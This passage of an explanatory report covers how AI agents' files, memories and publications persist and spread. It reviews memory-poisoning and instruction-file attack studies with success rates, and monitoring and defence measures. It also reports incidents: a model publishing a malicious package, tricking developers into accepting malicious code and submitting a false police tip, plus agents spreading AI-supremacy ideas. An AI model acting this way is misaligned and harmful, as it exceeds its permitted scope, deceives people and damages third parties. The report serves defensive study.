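The logs only partly fill this gap. According to Microsoft, audit logs do not distinguish agents from other identities by default. An agent's own identity appears as a service principal, the type of account that ordinary applications use, and an agent's user account appears as a user. An investigator has to look up the account's ID to find out whether it belongs to an agent. Sign-in logs are more convenient because, Microsoft says, they have a filter for agents, but they show when an agent gained access rather than which files it made.

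According to a clarification in the change log mentioned above, access policies aimed at agent identities do not cover an agent that acts on behalf of a user, because the user counts as the party requesting access. If the late-payers agent worked this way, a rule that blocks agents from the billing data would not stop it. The rule for the finance employee would apply instead, and that employee is allowed in. Using a person's access keeps the agent within that person's permissions but makes it harder to tell which of them did what. Giving the agent its own identity makes it visible but also lets it collect access that the people asking it questions may lack.

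A coding agent started from a terminal may have no separate identity. Strict controls could increase the number of poorly labelled agents. Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities across an organisation can lead teams to use application accounts instead, which are less transparent.

### NIST's open questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looking at how existing identity standards could work for agents from any vendor. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demonstration project using commercially available products. The project aims to link agents to specific users, so that someone remains accountable, and each action to the agent that took it. The planned logs include the data an agent generates, so they would cover artifacts as well as sign-ins.

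The document begins with questions on which NIST wanted comments, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or exist only for a task. A task-specific identity would show exactly which run produced a file, but only if the organisation kept a register of identities that no longer exist. Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether a user may see the result. The table of average payment delays raises this question, because the permissions on the original billing rows don't automatically carry over to it.

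The project would cover agents inside organisations and, for now, exclude external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore not help a website operator decide what to do with a post from an unknown agent.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which in November still described the demonstration project as planned. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) announces a summary of the comments and promises further material on a rolling basis. NIST staff have also started a blog series. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles in October. Organisations that deploy agents now have to make these choices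 before NIST's practical guide exists.

### When the employee leaves

Most organisations have a procedure for handling a departing employee's files, and it also covers any artifacts an agent has made among them. In Microsoft's cloud storage, an administrator can give a colleague access to the files when deleting the account. The colleague then has 30 days by default to save whatever is worth keeping, according to Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion*. Microsoft notes elsewhere that retention rules and legal holds take precedence over this process.

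The colleague has to decide what is worth keeping without knowing which files an agent made or why. A script called "refresh_v2" could be essential to a monthly report or left over from one afternoon. Moving everything is easiest, but it can preserve access that nobody has reviewed. Microsoft's *OneDrive* notice on departing employees describes an option to move files in bulk and keep their existing sharing permissions. This is useful for the late-payers report, but if the export was in the same folder, everyone who could open the export before the move still can.

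This procedure doesn't cover files on the laptop, so the billing export may remain there until the IT department wipes the machine. If the nightly job depends on the employee's account, it stops when an administrator disables the account, and the report keeps showing old figures. If the agent saved a separate database password for the job, the job may keep running. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant that access to end.

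An agent can itself be left without an owner. In *Manage declarative agent if user is deleted*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Häkkinen (2025) asked what happens to an agent made with Microsoft's Agent Builder when its creator's account is deleted. A Microsoft moderator answered that neither the creator nor the people it was shared with could use the agent any more. Colleagues who depended on the agent would lose it but keep whatever it had made for them.

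Sponsors are supposed to prevent such gaps. According to Microsoft's management guide, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves. Microsoft's page on sponsor workflows instead lists the transfer as a task an administrator must set up. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says that without such workflows the transfer happens silently. A manager could therefore become accountable for the late-payers agent without knowing it, and would be even less likely to know about the export.

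### When the agent is retired

Deleting a blueprint in Entra also removes the agent identities created from it, though the clean-up can take hours or days to start. An administrator has 30 days to restore them. Microsoft lists four kinds of object in this process: the blueprint, the blueprint's own account in the directory, the agent identities and the agents' user accounts. The list does not include the files, posts and scheduled jobs that the agents made elsewhere.

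Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent even about whether the automatic clean-up deletes the user accounts. Its explanation of the process includes them in the clean-up, but according to its FAQ, they remain, unable to sign in, until someone deletes them by hand. Its deletion instructions cover both cases by having administrators remove any accounts the clean-up missed.

Many agents are never formally retired because people just stop using them. Microsoft considers an abandoned agent with active permissions particularly dangerous because nobody is watching what it does. A policy now in preview, which an administrator must turn on, notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455.

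Inactivity is an imperfect sign that an agent is no longer needed. If the nightly refresh job signed in under the agent's identity, the agent could look active for years after anyone last read the report. Microsoft is also previewing policies that require someone to periodically reconfirm that an agent is still needed. This check could reveal that the nightly job is no longer needed, if the sponsor knows what the job is for.

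## How saved memories and instruction files steer later runs

The late-payers agent's note about the due dates is only a few lines long, but it may affect more of the company's work than the 40,000-row export does, because later sessions of the agent read it before starting work. If a note is wrong, or repeats something a stranger wrote, it can mislead every session that reads it.

### The write and re-read loop

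The loop starts when something enters the agent's context, such as a user's remark, an error message, a web page or an e-mail. The agent writes a note about the part it decides is worth keeping. In a later session, the harness loads the note into the prompt and the model acts on it. The model may then write more notes, which feed into later sessions.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with two formulas. Let M be the saved memories and U everything the user supplies in a session, including attached documents. The writing mechanism W adds memories to the store, so that M′ = M ∪ W(U, M). In a later session with new input U′, the retrieval mechanism R picks memories from the store and the model G produces the reply y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)). The original document is part of U but not of U′, so in the later session the model receives the saved memory without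 the document it came from.

The model itself may save memories by calling a memory tool, or a separate program such as Mem0 may read the conversation and save what seems useful. Such a program can run after the exchange, which is too late to filter the content before the agent reads it.

Products differ in how they select saved memories for the prompt. Some include every memory. Others have a second model choose, or search by embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) and load the memories closest to the request. The harness always loads instruction files, but the agent reads any notes those files refer to only if it decides to open them.

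What an agent saves usually helps its later runs. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes a coding agent that repaired a metadata bug in xarray, a data-processing library. When a related bug turns up in a later task, the saved history can show what caused the earlier failure, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix.

The loop can also run unattended. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes personal agents such as OpenClaw that run on a timer, check the inbox and contact the user only if something seems urgent. These background runs read and write the same memory as the user's conversations.

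### How a note loses its origin

Suppose someone comments on the shared late-payers report that finance no longer counts invoices under €500 as late. The agent reads the comment and saves a note to ignore invoices under €500. The comment showed who wrote it and where, so a careful reader could have asked whether that person sets finance policy. The note omits both details, and the next session finds it among the agent's own records of how the company works.

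How harnesses present memories can reinforce this. In the experiments for *The Memory Trap* (2026), the note appears as a user message under a heading that calls it the agent's memory, with a statement that earlier sessions saved it. The heading and statement explain how the text got into the prompt, but not who supplied the information.

Later processing can remove more of the history. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory's life into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing, and forgetting or rollback. During storage, software often merges and compresses notes. If it distils a planted entry into a general lesson, the lesson may rank higher in searches and look more authoritative than the original. A false claim can also gain credibility when a trusted tool repeats it, or when several notes that seem independent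 support it.

### Stale and wrong notes

A saved note can do damage without an attacker, as the late-payers note would once finance changed the table. Lin and colleagues point out that an old policy may be right to retrieve for a question about last year but wrong to follow in today's task. A search that compares only meanings could return it in both cases.

Other notes are wrong from the start. The survey describes PASB, a benchmark in which a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers test the agent in a new one. The saved notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. Agents relied on the claim less when the researchers edited those notes, so a person who finds an overconfident note can reduce its effect by editing it.

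An accurate note can mislead if the agent applies it too widely. *The Memory Trap* found that agents overgeneralise from harmless interactions. The researchers had models keep a note about a user and then gave them the note with a new task, such as grading a mathematical proof that the user presented as their own work. In the late-payers case, the employee might tell the agent not to ask before correcting a column heading. The agent could easily save this as "The user prefers not to be asked", which would be a poor guide for a later session that is about to delete a table.

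Checking notes one at a time would miss some problems. In MemForm, another benchmark in the survey, later behaviour could change depending on which experiences the system kept or the order in which it combined them, even when each experience was valid.

### Secrets copied during ordinary work

Agents also save information that should never be in a note, such as credentials. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem among its 406 security tasks for OpenClaw and two related platforms. The researchers planted a unique fake credential in each workspace and used a program to search for it in nine places, including the agent's replies, memory and logs.

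Twenty of the tasks are called "Sensitive Data Leak to Memory". The user asks for help with a connection problem or with onboarding a new team member, and asks the agent to save the key findings for later. The agent reads the project's configuration file, which contains passwords, and saves the findings. In any later conversation, the agent can repeat the passwords when asked what they found while debugging. Nobody has bad intentions, and the request to save the findings is reasonable.

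These 20 tasks belong to a group of 60 on persistent state, which also covers planted notes and altered settings. Across the group, attacks succeeded in 10.0% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw and in 80.0% with GPT-5.1-Codex on NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw that separates some processes. Most combinations of model and platform protected saved state poorly, but these rates cover all 60 tasks, not just the ones on copied passwords.

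SeClaw, the most heavily protected platform, audits memory and keeps snapshots that a user can restore. On the three kinds of task that involve memory, this lowered the average success rate by about one percentage point. One likely reason for the small drop is that integrity checks are meant to detect unauthorised edits, and the agent made these edits at the user's request. SeClaw's other changes had mixed effects. Across all persistent-state tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 76.7% on OpenClaw to 30.0% on SeClaw, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 10.0% to 31.7%.

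A credential vault addresses the cause more directly. The agent works with a placeholder, and the harness inserts the real password only when an authorised tool needs it. Because the agent never sees the password, it can't copy it into a note. None of the three platforms had a credential vault.

Personal details can accumulate in a similar way. Lin and colleagues describe simulations in which agents mentioned facts from a stored profile and users replied with more details, which reinforced the profile.

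### How often agents save planted text

An outsider who wants to misuse an agent's memory has to get text saved, and that text then has to change what the agent does. The success rates for these two steps can be far apart. Pulipaka and colleagues measured both for an attacker who controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. They built 700 pairs, each with a false memory and a document drawn from news articles, legal filings, code or other sources. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and in 200 it was meant to influence actions such as handling files. They used a language model to search for a reusable wording that would get assistants to save the memory.

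The researchers tested later use of the false memories separately, with the memories already in the store, so that they could fully test even models that rarely saved them. The table shows the results for models that write their own memories. The figures for use cover only requests on a related topic for which the harness had loaded the memory.

| Model | Saved, preferences | Used, preferences | Saved, actions | Used, actions |
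|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

The rate at which a model follows planted memories can be misleading on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a planted action memory in 60% of related tasks, but it saved such memories so rarely that few attacks could get that far. Across the whole chain, with a second model choosing which memories to load, attack success rates on related requests ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for preferences and from 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. On unrelated requests, they were at most 5%. Planted memories worked best when they looked like useful background for the task, which also makes them hard for a user to notice.

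Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the weakness exists in real products but does not measure how common it is.

Zhang and colleagues study a harder task for the attacker, who can send only one e-mail, gets no feedback, and must make the agent save a false memory without telling the user. Their attack, MemGhost, is a model trained to write such e-mails by practising on a simulated agent. The benchmark has 108 cases covering health, money, security and other risks. Each case places one malicious e-mail among ordinary ones in an inbox on a working mail server, then tests, with a normal request in a new session, whether the false memory changes the answer. The researchers used 52 cases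 for training and 56 for the results below.

| Agent and mode | Saved | Hidden from user | Later effect | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4, background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4, user present | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6, user present | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

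The rates of later effects are high partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the cases. They placed each of 200 candidate false memories directly into OpenClaw and kept only those that changed its behaviour. This selection does not inflate the saving rates. The attack also succeeded fully in about 80% of background runs on NanoClaw and Hermes, agents it was not developed on. Replacing the memory files with Mem0's searchable database did not stop it.

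Simple attacks fared much worse. Five handwritten methods had no complete success against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. This may explain why Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, found it difficult to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own instruction files, which they tried only in a preliminary exploration without a trained attacker. An agent that ignores a crude request in an e-mail may still follow a well-written one.

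### What planted text does in a trusted file

Text can get into an instruction file without anyone persuading the agent to add it. People share CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files in public repositories, and anyone who copies one gets every instruction in it. Gadgil and colleagues therefore started with the harmful text already in place. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested two models in Claude Code and two in Codex.

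The planted text was meant to make the agent expose a private key, install an outdated package with known security holes, or recommend a particular credit card. Each test consisted of a session with a relevant task, an unrelated session, and another session with a relevant task, and the researchers ran it ten times. In the table, the first two figures show how often the agent took the intended action in the first and third sessions. The figure in brackets shows how often the planted text was still in the memory files at the end.

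| Model | Expose a key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60%, 100% (100%) | 80%, 10% (100%) | 10%, 0% (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0% (100%) | 70%, 90% (100%) | 0%, 0% (90%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, 0% (0%) | 0%, 0% (100%) | 40%, 20% (50%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, 0% (20%) | 80%, 10% (100%) | 100%, 90% (100%) |

Haiku became more willing to expose the key because it had written the harmful code into the project in its first session and treated that code as a precedent in the later one. Haiku and GPT-5.5 rarely installed the package again, but only because it was already there. GPT-5.2 never installed it, but it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to carry it out.

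Opus recognised the credit card rule as planted, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. The rule usually stayed in the file, though, where a session with a weaker model could follow it. A user close to a usage limit might well switch to such a model.

With ten runs per combination, small differences mean little. Each aim also had its own file, so the results can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the file it was in. However, a live test in *Your Agent, Their Asset* points the same way. It ran 12 attack scenarios on a working OpenClaw installation with four models. When the researchers poisoned one part of the agent's saved state (its capabilities, identity or knowledge), average attack success rose from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%.

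Not every planted instruction has such an effect. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenCode on 36 programming tasks, using files that told the agents to leave out security checks. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. A general instruction to write worse code may be harder to act on than an order to install one package. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, whereas OpenCode almost always kept such mentions to its reasoning, which a developer may never read. Even agents that flagged the file as an attack sometimes wrote vulnerable code.

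### Screening and approval before writing

One objection to restricting memory is that an agent that saves less also learns less. *MemPoison* (2026) includes a control that rejects every new memory, good or bad, to measure what an agent would lose under a total ban.

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save memories from outside documents. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the planted preferences when given a plain instruction of this kind. An automatically optimised instruction cut the rate to 6.2% or less for all six models, but the rate for Kimi K2.6 rose to 64.6% when the attacker could adapt to the new wording. Models with the stricter instructions still saved what users directly asked them to. This result doesn't cover useful facts that an agent might save from a document without being asked.

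Software can also screen text before it reaches the store. *The Price of Safety* (2026) compares several ways to do this. One looks for eight suspicious patterns and needs no model. Another has a model judge every turn of the conversation, which uses tokens each time. Another blocks anything that did not come from the user, but it never applied in the test because the conversations had no record of origin and every turn counted as the user's. A test like this can't be used to measure what is lost by excluding outside information.

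*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a screening system that was good at catching planted instructions but caught none of 360 false facts. A false fact such as "Invoices under €500 don't count as late" looks like any other business rule, so only someone who knows the real rule can tell that it is false.

Requiring approval brings in a person who might know whether a change is correct. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to instruction files and other influential files. Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker measure, in which the user asks the agent to report what it checked and did. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, this reduced the share of attacks that both worked and stayed hidden from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the report helps only if the user reads it and removes the note. Neither study measured how carefully people read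 such reports after seeing many of them, and during a background run there may be nobody to ask.

### Recorded origin

When a false fact looks like a true one, it helps to know where it came from. *SMSR* (2026) argues that software has to record a memory's source when it saves the memory. Its proof applies to a fixed filter that checks only the memory's text and the current request, and it assumes that for any request there is a fluent sentence with a close enough embedding to match. Under that assumption, an attacker with unlimited resources can construct a memory that the filter accepts. Such a filter therefore can't be guaranteed to stop every attack, though it may still stop many ordinary ones.

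A record of where a note came from doesn't show that the note is true. Some systems add a cryptographic signature to each entry, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature only proves that an authorised component wrote the entry. If an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, the plugin's false notes will carry valid signatures.

Software also needs a rule for using the record. One method multiplies each note's relevance by a trust weight. Suppose a planted note has a relevance of 0.9 and a correct note from the user has 0.6. If outside sources get a weight of 0.8, the planted note scores 0.72 and still ranks first. A weight of 0.5 lowers its score to 0.45, below the user's note, but also halves the score of every useful outside note.

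*Utility Under Attack* reports both problems. The default weighting in the paper's software was too weak to have any effect. A stronger setting worked by excluding all untrusted content, which is harmless only if that content is useless. Otherwise, attackers can use the rule to deny the agent information it needs. This result is the clearest evidence for the objection about lost learning. For the late-payers agent, a strict rule would exclude both the false comment about small invoices and a correct one from the accountant who maintains the table.

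### Facts, instructions and expiry dates

Gadgil and colleagues suggest separating files into tiers, so that a low-trust note can supply facts but can't override safety rules. This would deal with notes that contain explicit instructions, but it helps less when a fact alone can change what the agent does. In their experiment, the vulnerable package came from a file of project preferences, and Opus treated the installation as normal set-up in nine of ten single-session trials. A tiered system would need a rule about installing packages as well as a rule about which files to trust.

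Making instruction files read-only would have stopped GPT-5.2 from copying the package instruction into AGENTS.md, but it would also have prevented some good repairs. In the key-exposure tests, GPT-5.2 removed the harmful text in all ten runs and GPT-5.5 in eight, and they added a rule against similar requests. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose an edit and have a person apply it, though this brings back the work of approving edits.

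Expiry works best for stale notes. If the note about the due dates expired after three months, the agent would have to check the database again, which takes a few queries. Lin and colleagues warn against basing expiry on how recently or often an agent used a note, because this can keep a planted entry while deleting a correct but rarely needed one. They also describe attacks in which later memory updates renew the planted text. A note must therefore keep its original expiry date when it is rewritten, or each new summary will extend it.

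The survey combines such measures into five requirements: authorised writing, traceable origin, retrieval limited to those with access, the ability to restore an earlier state, and tested deletion. To address the objection, it also requires the agent to reach a minimum score on tasks that depend on memory. Testers choose the tasks and set the minimum before they begin, and the minimum must be higher than the same agent's score with its memory switched off. An agent that saves nothing would be safe from planted notes but would fail this test.

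## How artifacts travel to other systems

A team can quickly delete a bad note from its own agent's memory. But if the agent has published the note or sent it to another company's agent, the team has to ask someone else to delete it, and may not know whom to ask. How far an artifact travels depends largely on whether a person has to act before it moves on.

| Route | What the agent needs | Who has to act for the artifact to move on | Who could recall it |
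|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised folder | Write access to the folder | Nobody, because the software copies it to every connected device | The folder's owner, except for copies saved elsewhere |
| Code repository | Permission to change the code, or a maintainer who accepts a proposed change | The maintainer, then everyone who downloads the new version | The maintainer, for the main copy only |
| Package registry | An account | Whoever installs the package, often an automated system | The publisher or the registry, for future downloads only |
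| Share link or public web app | A product that can publish | Anyone who has or finds the address | The user or the host, except for copies |
| Form on another site | A form that is open to everyone | The site's staff or its filters | The site's operator |
| Message or shared file between agents | A channel to the other agent | The receiving agent, if it saves the text and repeats it | The owner of each agent, for that agent |

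### Folders and repositories

Synchronised folders are easy to overlook because somebody set up the sharing long before the agent saved anything there. When the late-payers agent puts its report in the shared folder, the software copies it to the laptop of every colleague who keeps that folder offline. If the agent had saved the CSV export there too, 40,000 billing rows would have gone to the same laptops without anyone deciding to send them. Deleting the export from the folder would remove it from those laptops once they reconnect, but would not remove copies in a colleague's downloads or an e-mail attachment.

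A repository stores a project's code and its history. An agent can often add files directly to its owner's project, but on other people's projects it can only propose a change, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. If the maintainer accepts the change and later removes it from the main repository, it remains in any copies that others downloaded in the meantime.

This gives AI agents a reason to deceive maintainers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity tests with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, attributes 17 of 19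 unsanctioned actions in these tests to Mythos 5. Many of them were reportedly attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. AISI detected and contained the activity, and the database entry records no resulting harm.

### Share links and public apps

A share link is a web address that opens a conversation or document, usually without a password. Anyone who has the address can read the page, so forwarding the link gives the recipient access too. If search engines can index the page, strangers can find it without being sent the link.

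People can easily publish chatbot conversations by accident, as happened with ChatGPT and Grok in 2025. ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box that made it discoverable by search engines. OpenAI withdrew the option that summer after private-looking conversations appeared in search results. Shared conversations from Grok, xAI's chatbot, also appeared in search results, although its users had only pressed the share button. ChatGPT's checkbox didn't prevent accidental publication, but it gave users a chance to notice what they were doing.

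Agents that build web apps add a further problem, because an app often has a database that its users don't see. Suppose the finance employee had asked for an online dashboard of late payments instead of a report. The agent publishes a page with monthly averages and copies the 40,000 billing rows into a database behind it. If the agent has set the database's access rules too loosely, any program that queries it can download every row, while the page looks as the employee intended. Somebody would have to test what data a stranger can get from the app, because checking that the dashboard works would not reveal the exposed rows.

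The user can usually disable a share link or take down an app. However, search engines may keep showing an extract for a while, and the user cannot delete copies that readers have saved.

### A harmful package on PyPI

PyPI is the public registry from which people install most Python software. Anyone with an account can publish a package there, and many computers download packages automatically, so a package can get from its author to a stranger's machine without a person looking at it.

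Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how a harmful package took this route. In an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The model built the package to get into the fictional company's systems and published it on the real PyPI.

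Getting an account was the hardest part. The model needed an e-mail address, which required a phone number, and it tried and failed to find money to pay for the number. Eventually it found a free e-mail provider and registered. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained credentials from that company and used them to get into more of its systems. The model had not targeted the company and did not know it existed when it uploaded the package.

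Removing the package prevented further downloads, but it did not help the 15 systems that had already run it or recover the credentials. The owners could not respond until they found out, which took much longer than an hour. Anthropic began to review its old test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. The next day, Anthropic found the PyPI incident and two other break-ins among 141,006 runs, and it notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. By the time of publication it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

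Anthropic could do the review because it still had the transcripts. Without them, it might never have connected the package to one of its own tests. In July it promised to release the PyPI transcript with light redactions and withheld the others to protect the organisations involved.

Even a company with full access to its records can overlook part of them. The July search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in there, which had happened in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

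### How Anthropic revised its assessment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, which would be a fault in the model's own dispositions. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, so the model's mistaking real systems for simulated ones was arguably excusable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, takes a harsher view. In it, the company writes that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

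Anthropic now faults the model for biased reasoning, meaning that it interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and for recklessness, meaning that it is willing to cause harm to finish the task. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then convinced itself that it wasn't, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

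The main evidence comes from re-running the model from points in the original transcript with some content changed. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same tool outputs one at a time without the run's history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Measurements of the model's internal activity supported the same conclusion, though Anthropic calls that evidence weak.

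The revision weakens the case for relying on instructions to contain artifacts. If the July account were right, a more accurate prompt would probably have kept the package off PyPI. The September tests make this doubtful, because the model discounted a lot of accurate information. A closed network connection would have contained the package whatever the model concluded. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

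Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because that reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated. The released models' safeguards against cyberattacks would have blocked the publication, but testers had switched them off to measure what the model could do.

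In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

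### A false tip to the police

The author of a package can at least delete it from the registry, but most web forms don't let the sender withdraw a submission. On 18 July 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. It wrote that it might have information and falsely claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

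Claude was working on an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." A list of forbidden actions can miss those its author didn't foresee, and here one omission was enough to let the model send the false tip.

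A false tip that Claude submitted through a website was marked as spam and stored in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, and then found it in those records. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic could tell them that the tip was false, but it did not control the system that held the record.

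A filter on the receiving side contained the damage, much as PyPI's checks did. That was fortunate, because investigators could have wasted time on a plausible tip, and nothing in its text showed that a model had written it. People who run public forms didn't agree to take part in a test and can't be expected to catch every such submission.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action: submitting a sensitive form, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool that fetches web pages. Shortened links are less serious than the others, but each one also leaves a small record on someone else's computer. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world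 impact and that it has notified every government agency involved.

Fortune describes a separate case in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping just before submission. Having an agent stop at the last step is a common way to test it on a live site, but this depends entirely on the agent complying. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Turning off access prevents new records but doesn't remove any that earlier tests left behind.

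### Ideas that agents pass on

A message between agents can keep spreading if each recipient saves it and sends it to others. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread this way. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent that adopts it to pass it on. Unlike a false tip that stays with its recipient or a memory planted in a single agent, a mind virus is saved in one agent's notes and then passed to the next agent.

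In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. They could send one another private messages, edit shared files and keep memory files. One agent could only send messages, and its system prompt contained the idea being tested. The ideas were concern for whales, advocacy for AI welfare, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. To find wordings that spread well, the researchers had the language model Kimi K2.5 rewrite the starting prompt over several generations and kept the most successful versions. They counted an agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea.

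Harmless ideas spread in almost every model tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread in Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, Haiku agents who had received messages about whales began to write code for translating whale calls and planned to contact researchers, although they had no e-mail access. Gemini agents with the AI supremacy idea abandoned their assigned work, wrote manifestos into the project folder and edited a start-up file so that the text would reappear. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

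The ideas spread less readily to agents farther from the first one. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which could reach all the rest, the ideas seldom got past that second agent.

The second experiment tested longer chains. After two agents exchanged messages, the harness wiped their contexts, so only their files survived to the next meeting. Each newly infected agent then met others that had not seen the message. Each agent had an empty memory file and, as in OpenClaw, an editable instruction file called SOUL.md.

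Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried messages that asked agents to create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, label every code change, delete files from a user's home folder, or run an installation script from an unknown source. After the same kind of optimisation, all four messages spread among both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash agents. A fifth, meant to extract secrets, failed on Haiku and had some success on Gemini.

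How well a message spread depended strongly on where the previous agent had saved it. The table shows what happened when an infected agent met a new one.

| Where the sender had the message | New agent infected | Sender failed to pass it on | New agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Instruction file, saved by the agent itself | 55% | 23% | 22% |
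| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had saved the message in an ordinary file often missed or ignored it after waking up, which broke the chain without any agent having to refuse. Of the infected agents, 88% had saved it in the instruction file. Write access to that file therefore contributes more to the spread than access to ordinary storage.

### A reproduction number for artifacts

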